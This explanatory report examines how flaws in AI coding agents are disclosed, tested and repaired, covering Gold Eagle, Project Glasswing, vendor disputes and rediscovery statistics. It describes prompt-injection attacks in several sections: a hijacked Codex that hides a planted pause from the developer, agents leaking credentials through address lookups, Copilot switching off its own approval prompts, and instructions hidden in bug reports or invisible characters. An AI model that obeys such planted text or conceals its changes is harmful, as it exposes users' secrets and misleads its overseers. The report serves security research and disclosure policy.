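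The US government launched a larger coordinator, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. The White House (2026) says it will collect reports from across industries, reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders which problems to deal with first. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. Collecting reports in one place could help maintainers who receive reports of the same flaw from several AI companies.

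Gold Eagle's announcement doesn't answer many of the questions that critics ask about rival testers. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists these open questions, including which companies take part, how the programme chooses software to test and how long participants keep the findings to themselves. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

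A government may favor neither OpenAI nor Google but still have its own uses for the flaws it finds. The executive order behind Gold Eagle gives a role to the director of the National Security Agency, which also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. Vendors have to trust that no agency will keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it, and a Chinese AI company is unlikely to have that trust.

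Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, test AI systems with the developers' cooperation. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is close to what supporters of neutral testing want, but it depended on OpenAI inviting the testers. A small company's MCP connector is unlikely to get the same attention.

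### Independent researchers and auditors

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for people who report flaws. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it might affect. Such a centre would suit prompt injection well, because text that hijacks one company's agent often works on another's, and reporting it to only one vendor leaves the others' users exposed.

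The proposal covers more than software security, and such a centre could easily receive more reports than it can sort. It also relies on developers to join.

Independent researchers may have to work with weaker tools too. Under Anthropic's programme, an individual with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the "Defense Access" tier. Only organisations can apply for "Red Team Access", which adds authorised attacks on live systems. Todd reports that when Anthropic tested multi-stage attacks, the individual's tier blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while the organisations' tier blocked none and the model completed 34. These limits keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they also let Anthropic decide how capable a model a freelance researcher gets from it, even when that researcher wants to examine Claude Code.

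Outside auditors avoid several of the problems with testing by rivals. A contracted security firm can read private source code and inspect the vendor's servers, which a rival normally cannot. But the vendor usually chooses the scope, pays for the audit and decides who sees the results, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Large customers could weaken that incentive by commissioning the audit themselves and making it a condition of buying the product.

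### Testing by consent

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. They had agreed to the exchange in advance and relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests. The tests covered behaviour such as flattering users or helping with harmful requests. They did not cover faults in the companies' coding agents, and a patch cannot fix a model's tendency to flatter people.

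The exchange showed that direct competitors can give each other access. The same method could work for software, with each company providing a test copy of its agent and a contact who can order fixes. But both companies control the terms, so they can leave out an embarrassing product. Unless they commit to a publication date beforehand, either may also press the other not to publish.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a broader process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and the remedies they have found. The company says it is piloting this with other AI labs. Developers can also share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A warning shared there can reach several large developers at once, but Just Security notes that the Forum includes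 no startups or smaller companies, and that SpaceXAI is not a member either. Many agent frameworks and connectors come from small companies and volunteers, so a warning shared only within the Forum would not reach the developers of much AI tooling.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far at sharing a security tool among competitors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that selected organisations could use the restricted model Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA, but not OpenAI. More than 40 other organisations received access, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

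Anthropic gave the model to those additional organisations so they could scan their own software and open-source code. A company that scans its own products chooses the targets and orders the repairs, which removes most of the suspicion about a competitor's motives. But because the company controls the process, the arrangement puts no pressure on one that doesn't want to look for flaws.

At first the partners' agreements restricted what they could share. Babu of Reuters reported on 18 May that Anthropic had changed this. Partners may now share findings, tools and code at their discretion with other companies' security teams, regulators, maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms. Anthropic said there had never been a specific Glasswing confidentiality agreement. Partners had asked for the original protections because they feared attackers would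 target them.

The change allows partners to share findings but does not require it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes a continuing complaint that a few dozen organisations still saw what the model could find before everyone else. If a partner discovers a flaw in a library that its competitors also use, it can fix its own copy and delay telling them. Project Zero's rule against early access is stricter on this point.

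Anthropic also decides who gets access. In October it merged Glasswing into the verification programme and moved existing partners to the tier with the fewest blocks, where it reviews applicants together with the US government. A company that makes a competing coding agent therefore needs a rival's approval to use one of the best tools for securing that agent. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be ideal for this work in the medium term, which is roughly what critics of rival testing want.

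The programme's results are hard to judge from outside. Todd reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them high or critical in severity. The figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of those partners said how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

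### Competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition. A company that tests a rival's product on its own initiative and reports a flaw has made no such agreement, so the law has little bearing on it. The legal risk grows when competitors coordinate, for example by agreeing to delay bad news about each other, revealing plans for unreleased products while discussing a flaw, or jointly boycotting a smaller company's tool on security grounds. Adversarial testing therefore carries less antitrust risk than the cooperative testing that worried vendors tend to prefer.

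Ordinary security reports should carry little antitrust risk, even between companies that cooperate. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyber threats. Cooley's *FTC and DOJ* gives the addresses used in fraudulent emails as an example of such information. A technical description of a flaw similarly reveals nothing about prices or sales.

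Companies have less guidance on wider cooperation. The FTC and DOJ withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024, and National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026) reports that they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. A company can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but according to Just Security, the answer often takes months, which is too long for a 30-day disclosure deadline.

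This uncertainty seems to affect how companies behave. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, but were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for an antitrust safe harbor, a rule that would protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity from prosecution. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) wanted one too, but not for firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. That condition could exclude Google and NVIDIA, depending on how the agencies defined the markets. It would protect startups from a cartel but would discourage some of the best-equipped testers from cooperating.

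### Why rivals are hard to replace

Supporters of cross-company testing reply that neutral bodies cannot match the companies' resources or motivation. AI developers have their strongest models before anyone else does, engineers who build agents, and enough computing power to search huge amounts of code. A rival also has a reason to look hard and keep pressing after the vendor says no, while a contractor has to worry about getting the next contract. Replacing Project Zero with a neutral body half as capable would leave more flaws for attackers to find.

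The argument about computing power is most convincing for mature software such as browsers and operating systems, where earlier testers have already found the easy flaws. AI tooling is younger. Randolph Barr of the security firm Cequence told SiliconANGLE that the individual techniques in the NemoClaw attack were not new, and that web pages had used the main one for over a decade. A small team with no frontier model of its own could find a flaw like that. Independent researchers on a modest budget might therefore find more flaws in agents and connectors than in Windows.

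A neutral body could also supervise rivals without searching for flaws itself. If finders sent it a copy of each report on the day they notified the vendor, it could later check whether two competitors had been given the same number of days to fix their flaws, and whether the finder had patched its own products first. This would take far less computing power than searching for flaws. But it would also put reports of many companies' unrepaired flaws in one place, which would be an attractive target for thieves and intelligence agencies.

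## Whether vendors accept flaws in AI agents as theirs to fix

A disclosure deadline puts no pressure on a vendor that denies there is anything to fix. Makers of AI agents often deny this. They may say that the attacker already controlled the machine or that the product worked as designed, and sometimes they are right.

### NVIDIA's report on Codex

The best-documented disagreement between two large AI companies concerns AGENTS.md, a file developers use to give coding agents standing instructions about a project. OpenAI's Codex treats the file as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how its AI Red Team exploited that trust.

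Most software relies on outside libraries, whose code runs with the permissions of the program that uses them. The team wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it and printed a greeting. When Codex built the program in its isolated workspace, the library detected the workspace from one of its settings and overwrote AGENTS.md. In ordinary development environments, it left the file unchanged.

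The developer in the test had asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex instead followed the new file and made the program pause for five minutes when it started. The file also had instructions to hide the pause and to leave a comment with instructions for other AI tools not to mention it. The summary of the proposed change omitted the pause. The attack was crude, since anyone who ran the program would notice the delay and the old greeting, but a real attacker could choose something subtler.

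NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the developer would see the change in the diff, the line-by-line display of edits. NVIDIA answered that attackers could use AI to adapt their code and that people reviewing diffs by hand miss things. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and planned no changes.

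OpenAI argues that a malicious library can already run any code. If the developer ships the program, the library usually ships with it, so the attacker could put the pause in the library without using Codex. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", but argues that control of the agent adds a new dimension to an old kind of attack. One practical difference is that the agent writes into the developer's own code, so what Codex wrote remains even if somebody later removes the library.

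The argument depends on the assumption that an attacker must already be running code in the workspace to change AGENTS.md. If that is true, hijacking Codex adds persistence and some concealment to the access the attacker already has, and OpenAI's answer is reasonable. If an outsider can get text into the file more easily, the file gives them a way into the workspace. NVIDIA's test did not show an easier method, though other researchers found one a year later.

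NVIDIA published on 20 April 2026, 244 days after OpenAI's final answer. Under Project Zero's "won't fix" rule, the details would have come out eight months earlier. NVIDIA may have used a mild tone because OpenAI was right, or because OpenAI was a valued customer.

Anthropic accepted a related report of an attack that had fewer requirements. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a project's configuration files could make Claude Code run commands and leak the user's Anthropic credentials. The victim only had to download and open an untrusted project. Anthropic worked with the researchers, from the security firm Check Point, and the flaws received two CVEs.

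Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes instructions hidden in a file name. Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design of "workspace trust", a feature of its code editor that lets users mark a project folder as safe. By that reasoning, a user who trusts a folder also accepts the risk from any hostile text inside it.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published flaws in AI products almost daily on his blog, Embrace The Red. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, most about coding agents, and covers products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and Amazon. One stated aim of the series, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), was to hold unresponsive vendors to account.

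Rehberger often started by getting an agent to reveal its instructions and list of tools. He then looked for an action the agent would take without asking the user, and tested whether planted text could trigger it.

- **Claude Code** normally asked before running a command, but its list of exceptions included commands that look up internet addresses. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that an attacker could have the agent put a password or key into the address, which sends it to whoever runs the server for that address.
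- **GitHub Copilot** could edit a project's settings without asking, and one setting switched off all requests for approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how planted text could change that setting and then run commands.
- **Amazon Q Developer** classed a file-search command as read-only and ran it without approval. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, the command can also start other programs.

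The table adds three reports from the same summer by other finders. It gives the number of days from each report to the repair, or to publication if there was no repair.

| Product | Finder | Vendor's response | Days to repair | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | AimLabs | Patched | 1 | Yes |
| Claude Code | Rehberger | Rated high severity, patched | 11 | Yes |
| Amazon Q, file search | Rehberger | Patched without announcement | 13 | No |
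| Gemini CLI | Tracebit | Patched | 28 | None reported |
| Amazon Q, hidden text | Rehberger | Resolved | 34 | No |
| GitHub Copilot | Rehberger and two others | Already tracking it, patched in the monthly release | 44 | Yes |
| Windsurf | HiddenLayer | No answer | Unrepaired after 77 | None reported |
| Google Jules, hidden text | Rehberger | Had accepted the underlying bug in 2024 | Unrepaired after 81 | None reported |
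| Devin | Rehberger | Acknowledged, then no answer | Unrepaired after more than 120 | None reported |

The added rows come from CyberScoop on Cursor, SC Media on Gemini CLI and HiddenLayer (2025) on Windsurf.

Every vendor in the table that fixed its flaw did so in less than half of Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The others had not released a fix when the finder published. Nine cases chosen by their finders are too few to give reliable rates, but a shorter deadline would have made little difference in any of these cases. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* says Devin's maker, Cognition, acknowledged the report within days and then ignored questions about a fix.

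*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) suggested that vendors mostly left flaws unfixed when fixing them would have made the tool much less useful. Devin, for example, is sold as an agent that works unsupervised, and it would lose much of that appeal if it stopped to ask permission for every risky step.

Usefulness doesn't explain every delay, though. Cursor patched AimLabs' flaw in a day, but Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* says the company left another unrepaired for more than six months and 197 versions. That flaw involves no prompt injection. A developer triggers it just by opening a project that contains a program with the same name as a common developer tool. If the finder's account is accurate, Cursor's problem was with handling reports.

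Anthropic's responses to Rehberger also varied. It fixed Claude Code in 11 days, but Rehberger (2025) says in *Agentic ProbLLMs* that the company closed a report about Claude's ability to operate a computer as "Informative". In the reported attack, text on a web page led Claude to download and run a hostile program, and Anthropic replied that its disclaimer already covered the risk. The responses probably differed because Anthropic had promised that Claude Code would ask before running commands, and the attack broke that promise. The computer-use feature came with a warning and no such promise, so a vendor can reduce the number of flaws it has to accept by promising less.

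Amazon repaired the file-search flaw quickly but declined to list it in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It asked Rehberger to delay publication for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE identifier, then decided that the attack "first requires system compromise". That is hard to reconcile with the demonstration, in which a developer only asked the agent to explain a file. Amazon Web Services described the problems in *Prompt Injection Issues in Kiro and Q IDE plugins* (2025), 82 days after the repair.

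### OX Security and the Model Context Protocol

In April 2026 the firm OX Security published a finding about MCP itself. The protocol lets an application start a connector as a program on the same computer, using a command stored in the application's configuration. Anthropic's official development kits pass that command to the operating system, so anyone who can change the configuration can run a command of their choice.

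According to Zealynx's *Anthropic MCP SDK Vulnerability (April 2026)*, the problem affects software development kits for four programming languages, with over 150 million downloads between them. About 7,000 public servers use the kits. These figures measure how widely developers use the code, and many of those servers may not let strangers change the configuration.

Claw Times reports that Anthropic called this "expected behavior" and said developers were responsible for checking what they pass to the kit. Anthropic declined to change the protocol's architecture, but about a week after OX's first report, it updated its security documentation to say developers should use this kind of connector with caution.

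Anthropic's argument is reasonable. The feature is meant to run a command, and it doesn't endanger users who set up their own connectors. It becomes dangerous when an application lets a web form or a stranger's project file supply the command. The application's developer can know where that text came from, which the kit usually has no way to detect. NVIDIA likewise holds application developers responsible for prompt injection.

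OX's evidence against this is how often developers got it wrong. It made more than 30 disclosures and found over ten serious flaws with CVEs in separate projects. An attacker could exploit the flaw in Windsurf without the victim clicking anything. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* argues that "by design" is a weak defence when the design keeps producing the same critical flaw in the products built on it. A kit could, for instance, refuse any program not on an approved list unless the developer overrides the check, which would protect applications even if their maintainers don't know about OX's findings.

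Such a change would also break some connectors that work today. GitHub accepted similar breakage when it disabled the dangerous commands in Actions in 2020, but it had also acknowledged that its own feature was at fault. Anthropic had not acknowledged fault, so OX had to pursue fixes in the products built on MCP one at a time.

### The Black Hat research of 2026

Many projects now run coding agents automatically to sort bug reports or review code. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security firm Novee showed how a stranger could attack these agents in the public code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) says the attacker could use an account with no special permissions to open a bug report containing planted text.

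At Anthropic and Google, this was enough to run code on the machines that did the automated work. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that Google's Gemini CLI could run commands from a project's settings file before its sandbox had started. It also reports that Claude Code could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking for permission, and that the researchers used those requests to send stolen data out.

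The attack on OpenAI's agent gave the attacker control of its next run. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that an early stage of the workflow could write to AGENTS.md, and instructions planted in that file carried over to later stages.

| Case | Finder | Vendor's response | Days to repair | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and AGENTS.md, 2025 | NVIDIA | No changes planned, after 49 days | No repair | None reported |
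| MCP connectors, 2026 | OX Security | Expected behaviour, warning added | No change to the protocol | Only for products built on it |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Novee | Several patches | Not published | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI, 2026 | Novee | Rated 10 out of 10, changed what the tool trusts | Not published | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Codex workflow, 2026 | Novee | Separated the stages, documented AGENTS.md as untrusted | Not published | None reported |

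Novee's attack on OpenAI undermines the assumption behind OpenAI's 2025 answer to NVIDIA, because the attacker needed no malicious library and no code running beforehand. A bug report was enough to get instructions into AGENTS.md, and OpenAI now tells developers to treat the file as untrusted in such workflows. OpenAI may still have been right about NVIDIA's case, since NVIDIA attacked Codex in its hosted workspace and Novee attacked an automated workflow. But NVIDIA had identified the weak point, an instruction file that the agent trusts and other software can write to, a year before Novee showed an easy way to exploit it.

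OpenAI's fix protects only its own repository. Underhill reports that the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed, because they have to make the same change themselves.

### What 264 vendors say they will accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies in general treat such reports. They took 264 vendors from product lists by the market analyst Gartner and looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt, a standard file that lists where to send reports. They found 168 policies or contact points. Two researchers separately coded a sample of the passages about AI and largely agreed. The team also used archived pages to trace policy changes up to August 2025.

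Of the vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. For the other 36%, the team found no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws, compared with 48% of companies that make models.

Piao and colleagues then sorted the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors explained how to report at least some AI flaws. They included Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as OpenAI, which qualified mainly because it offered a separate channel for AI problems. The 115 "silent" vendors had policies that did not address AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, 96 had no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

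The policies that named particular AI flaws accepted some kinds far more readily than others.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Evading limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
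| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the individual cases. Vendors accept a flaw more readily when the policy describes it by the harm to data or accounts than when it describes what the model did. Tests that show clear harm should therefore be accepted more often than ones like NVIDIA's five-minute pause, in which nothing was stolen. Vendors that excluded a flaw most often said it had no demonstrable security impact or was expected model behaviour. Some said nobody could reproduce it consistently, and two said they could not patch it.

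The study measures companies' written policies, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its policy. Cursor's policy did not mention AI, yet Cursor patched prompt-injection flaws. Amazon's policy did mention AI, but when Rehberger tried to report a flaw in Amazon Q, the reporting form did not cover Amazon's AI products. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says Amazon took several days to add them.

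Piao and colleagues also point out that an application may run on another company's model, so its vendor may receive reports about a model it doesn't control. They recommend that application vendors either forward these reports or tell researchers which model the application uses and where to send them.

### What counts as a repair

A programmer can usually check a patch for an ordinary bug by rerunning the input that triggered it and reading the code to see whether similar inputs will also fail. Neither check works for a language model, because its response to the same input can vary from one run to the next, and it may refuse a request in one wording but comply with it in another.

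There is no agreed failure rate below which a model's tendency to obey planted instructions counts as fixed. Even if a vendor's training reduces the rate at which its model obeys a certain kind of planted instruction to 1%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Rewording the instruction may improve the odds.

Rehberger's tests show that a model's refusals can be unreliable. Claude sometimes refused to send data to web addresses that security testers commonly use, but complied when the address was unfamiliar. Devin refused hostile instructions on one page but followed them when Rehberger split them across two. In a GitHub researcher's tests, reported by The Stack in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks best of the models tried but could still be "reliably tricked". Newer models may resist better, but the vendor still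 cannot rule out that some wording will get past them.

Most of the accepted repairs therefore changed the software around the model. Amazon's updates made its agent ask the user before running the commands Rehberger had abused. Anyone can check this change, but the protection depends on users reading what they approve. In Kiro, another Amazon coding tool, the new approval request appears only in "Supervised" mode, so users who run the agent on "Autopilot" did not get the same protection. The conference paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) criticizes the industry for shifting responsibility to users in this way.

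A warning in the documentation is weaker still. It can help careful developers but doesn't change products already in use. By that standard, Anthropic's note about MCP was not a repair. OpenAI's handling of the Novee report was a partial repair because OpenAI also changed its own workflow.

Testers can get a yes-or-no answer on whether a flaw is fixed by assuming that the model follows the planted text completely, then checking whether the reported harm still occurs. If the agent can no longer reach the password file or send data to a stranger's server, the vendor has fixed that flaw, even if the model still follows planted instructions. NVIDIA's advice to enforce limits outside the model fits this test. The test would not settle Willison's harder cases, where the dangerous action is also the one customers pay for.

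### Whether a model should get a CVE

The disagreement over repairs extends to whether flaws in AI models should be listed in the public CVE catalogue. NVIDIA wants CVEs kept for frameworks and applications. Before assigning one to a model, it would ask whether the model failed at its intended calculation in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. Nearly any model can leak traces of its training data or be manipulated by hostile input, so a separate entry for each would only repeat what defenders already know.

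Some attacks that appear to involve a model don't depend on its calculations. For example, certain file formats for storing models can carry program code, which runs when a framework loads the file. Switching to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model's numbers, so NVIDIA would assign the CVE to the framework.

The recent record mostly supports NVIDIA's position. *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), as reproduced by GCVE, attributes the Claude Code flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" rather than to the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that two Check Point researchers disclosed eleven flaws in agent frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's ADK, and placed the fault in the frameworks. Amazon has also become more willing to catalogue such problems. The title of AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) includes "via Prompt Injection", but the entry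 describes a connector that could send credentials to a server it should have refused.

The best case against NVIDIA's rule comes from Google's Gemini models. Gemini could read certain characters that don't appear on screen, so an attacker could hide instructions in a bug report that looked harmless to a person. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says Google accepted a report about this as a valid bug in February 2024. The problem worsened when Gemini 2.5 followed the hidden text more reliably. In December 2025 Rehberger wrote that Google still hadn't addressed it in the model or its API.

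This flaw nearly passes NVIDIA's second test. Rehberger notes that some models do not follow instructions written in hidden characters, so developers would learn from an identifier that Gemini does, and could remove the characters before passing text to it. Without a shared entry, each developer has to discover the problem alone, and Google's own coding agent, Jules, inherited it. NVIDIA could reply that the interface should filter the characters, which would make this a software flaw. But the interface runs on Google's servers, and companies often don't assign CVEs to flaws there. OpenAI, for example, excludes those flaws as well as model behaviour and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add a further layer of protection. A flaw of this kind could therefore go without a CVE whether it is attributed to the model or to the interface.

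Vendors can sometimes repair a particular model, too. In April 2025, Tenable found that a link in Gemini's reply could leak personal details Gemini had stored about a user. Google classed the problem as an "Abuse Risk" and reduced the immediate danger by reverting to an earlier version of the model. The model's version therefore mattered to users just as a software version would. At least one catalogue entry already records such information. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025) describes a prompt injection in a particular version of Windsurf when it uses the model SWE-1.

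Piao and colleagues describe a wider disagreement behind this. One side holds that only the result matters, so a leak of customer data is a vulnerability whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. The other holds that AI flaws need their own rules, because nobody wrote the faulty behaviour or can delete it. The first view is more useful for deciding who must act, because a finder can name the harm and the vendor whose software allowed it even while researchers argue about the model. The exception is when a model has a known quirk that other models lack, because NVIDIA's rule then leaves developers without a warning they could use.

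### What systematic testing adds

Testing many products with one method reveals when competitors have made the same mistake. On 6 June 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let Claude Code leak data through address lookups. Amazon Q had nearly the same flaw, and Amazon released a fix 53 days later, on 29 July. Copilot and Kiro both let the agent edit settings that controlled its own permissions. Testers could shorten such gaps by checking every comparable product for each new flaw they find. Private reports to one vendor at a time can do this only if the finder or the vendor shares the lesson with others.

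The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers who found flaws in their agents, then said little about the flaws. This gave makers of similar agents less chance to check their own products for the same problems.

Repeated testing also catches vendor answers that are out of date. OpenAI's 2025 judgment depended on how an attacker could reach AGENTS.md, and those routes changed as projects began to run agents on bug reports from strangers. When a vendor answers "won't fix", the finder should record the vendor's assumption and test it again when the product or its use changes.

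The case for having rivals do this work is weaker. Rehberger tested more than a dozen products as an independent researcher, and security firms found most of the other flaws. NVIDIA's report on Codex is the only one here in which a major AI company examined another's agent, and it did not lead to a fix. Several researchers also found the same flaws independently. Two others found the Copilot problem that Rehberger reported, and Microsoft was already tracking it. Finding such flaws has not so far required a rival's resources, and attackers could presumably find them too.

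## How long a vendor should get before publication

A finder who keeps a flaw secret while the vendor works on it is assuming that no attacker will find it first. That assumption looks doubtful for AI tooling, where several researchers have independently reported the same flaws. But publishing an unrepaired flaw reveals it to every attacker at once, so a shorter wait is not necessarily safer. The right period depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw and what the vendor and its users can do in the meantime.

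### The trade-off

Suppose attackers discover a given flaw at a steady rate of r per day. The chance that at least one finds it within T days is 1 − e^(−rT). A deadline of T days has to balance this risk against the chance that the vendor still has no repair on day T, multiplied by the harm that publication would add. A shorter deadline lowers the first risk and usually raises the second.

How long a vendor should get depends heavily on how likely hostile finders are to discover the same flaw. Suppose they discover 5.7% of flaws in a year, the figure from a RAND study of rediscovery in general. The chance that they find any one flaw is then about 1.4% in 90 days and 0.5% in 30. If they instead find half of all flaws within 90 days, they find about 21% within 30.

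If a vendor always finishes on the last permitted day, cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 brings its repairs forward by 60 days. But it will miss the new deadline on some flaws, and those will become public unrepaired. If a published flaw counts the same as one an attacker has found, the cut is worthwhile as long as the share of misses stays below 1 − e^(−60r), the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw during the 60 days saved. That chance is 37% at the high rate and about 1% at the low rate, where one extra miss in a hundred cancels the benefit.

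Even a limit of 37% favors the short deadline too much, because a rediscovery may reveal the flaw to only one attacker, while publication reveals it to all of them. If publication does five times as much harm as a rediscovery, the limit at the high rate falls to about 6%.

Some vendors can't work faster, because the repair has to pass long tests or wait for other companies. A shorter deadline then publishes the flaw sooner without speeding up the repair. Earlier publication can still help users who can protect themselves, such as by switching off a feature, but only if an attacker already has the flaw. At the low rate, attackers have about one flaw in 70 by day 90, so the warning would have to prevent as much harm in that one case as publication causes in the other 69 combined. At the high rate, attackers have half the flaws by day 90, and a warning users can act on is much easier to justify.

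### What the rediscovery studies measured

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, dating from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group that supplied them to customers. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. For each year, they calculated the share of the remaining flaws that had become public, then removed those flaws before moving on to the next year. The median annual share was 5.76%, which is the source of the 5.7% figure. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and zero for 30-day intervals.

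The 5.7% median yearly loss accurately describes a stockpile, but it is a poor guide to a newly reported flaw. Yearly losses varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, and the median doesn't show how bad the worst years were. The stock in any year also included flaws that had already survived for some time.

A second analysis in the same study gives a better estimate. It followed 127 of the flaws from the day the group found them, and estimated that a quarter became public within 1.51 years and half within about five. If the rate were steady over those first 1.51 years, about 17% of new flaws would become public within a year and 4.6% within 90 days, three times what the 5.7% implies. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the 127 exclude flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons.

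Both estimates count only flaws that somebody made public, so they miss discoveries that attackers kept secret. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that private exploit developers and public bug hunters look for different flaws and use different methods, which would make overlap between their findings unusually rare.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the bug records of four software projects. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it, and looked mainly at flaws of high or critical severity.

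| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures. The first version relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but some of those appeared only because Google's automatic testing system had reported the same flaw more than once. Removing such cases lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The revised count still includes flaws that both the automatic system and an outsider found, which is reasonable because attackers can run similar tools.

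OpenSSL's low rate is probably due to incomplete records. Two teams found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them. Less serious flaws may also be rediscovered more often. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of flaws in its most severe grade were duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades.

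The two studies' findings are closer than they appear. Ablon and Bogart's data imply that about 17% of new flaws become public in their first year, and Herr and colleagues found 12.7% overall. The studies differ more on the first three months, the period that matters most for setting a deadline.

| Basis of the estimate | Found again within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Private exploits, 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.4% |
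| Private exploits, newly found flaws | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Chrome, as recorded | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Android, as recorded | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Assumption that half are found within 90 days | 21% | 50% |

The Chrome and Android figures don't fit a steady rate of rediscovery. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so even a 30-day deadline comes too late for most of them. If rediscovery had risen steadily to 9.5% by day 90, it would have reached only 3.3% by day 30, and a repair on day 30 instead of day 90 would have prevented 6.2 percentage points of rediscovery. In the Chrome records, the earlier repair would have prevented 2.6 points.

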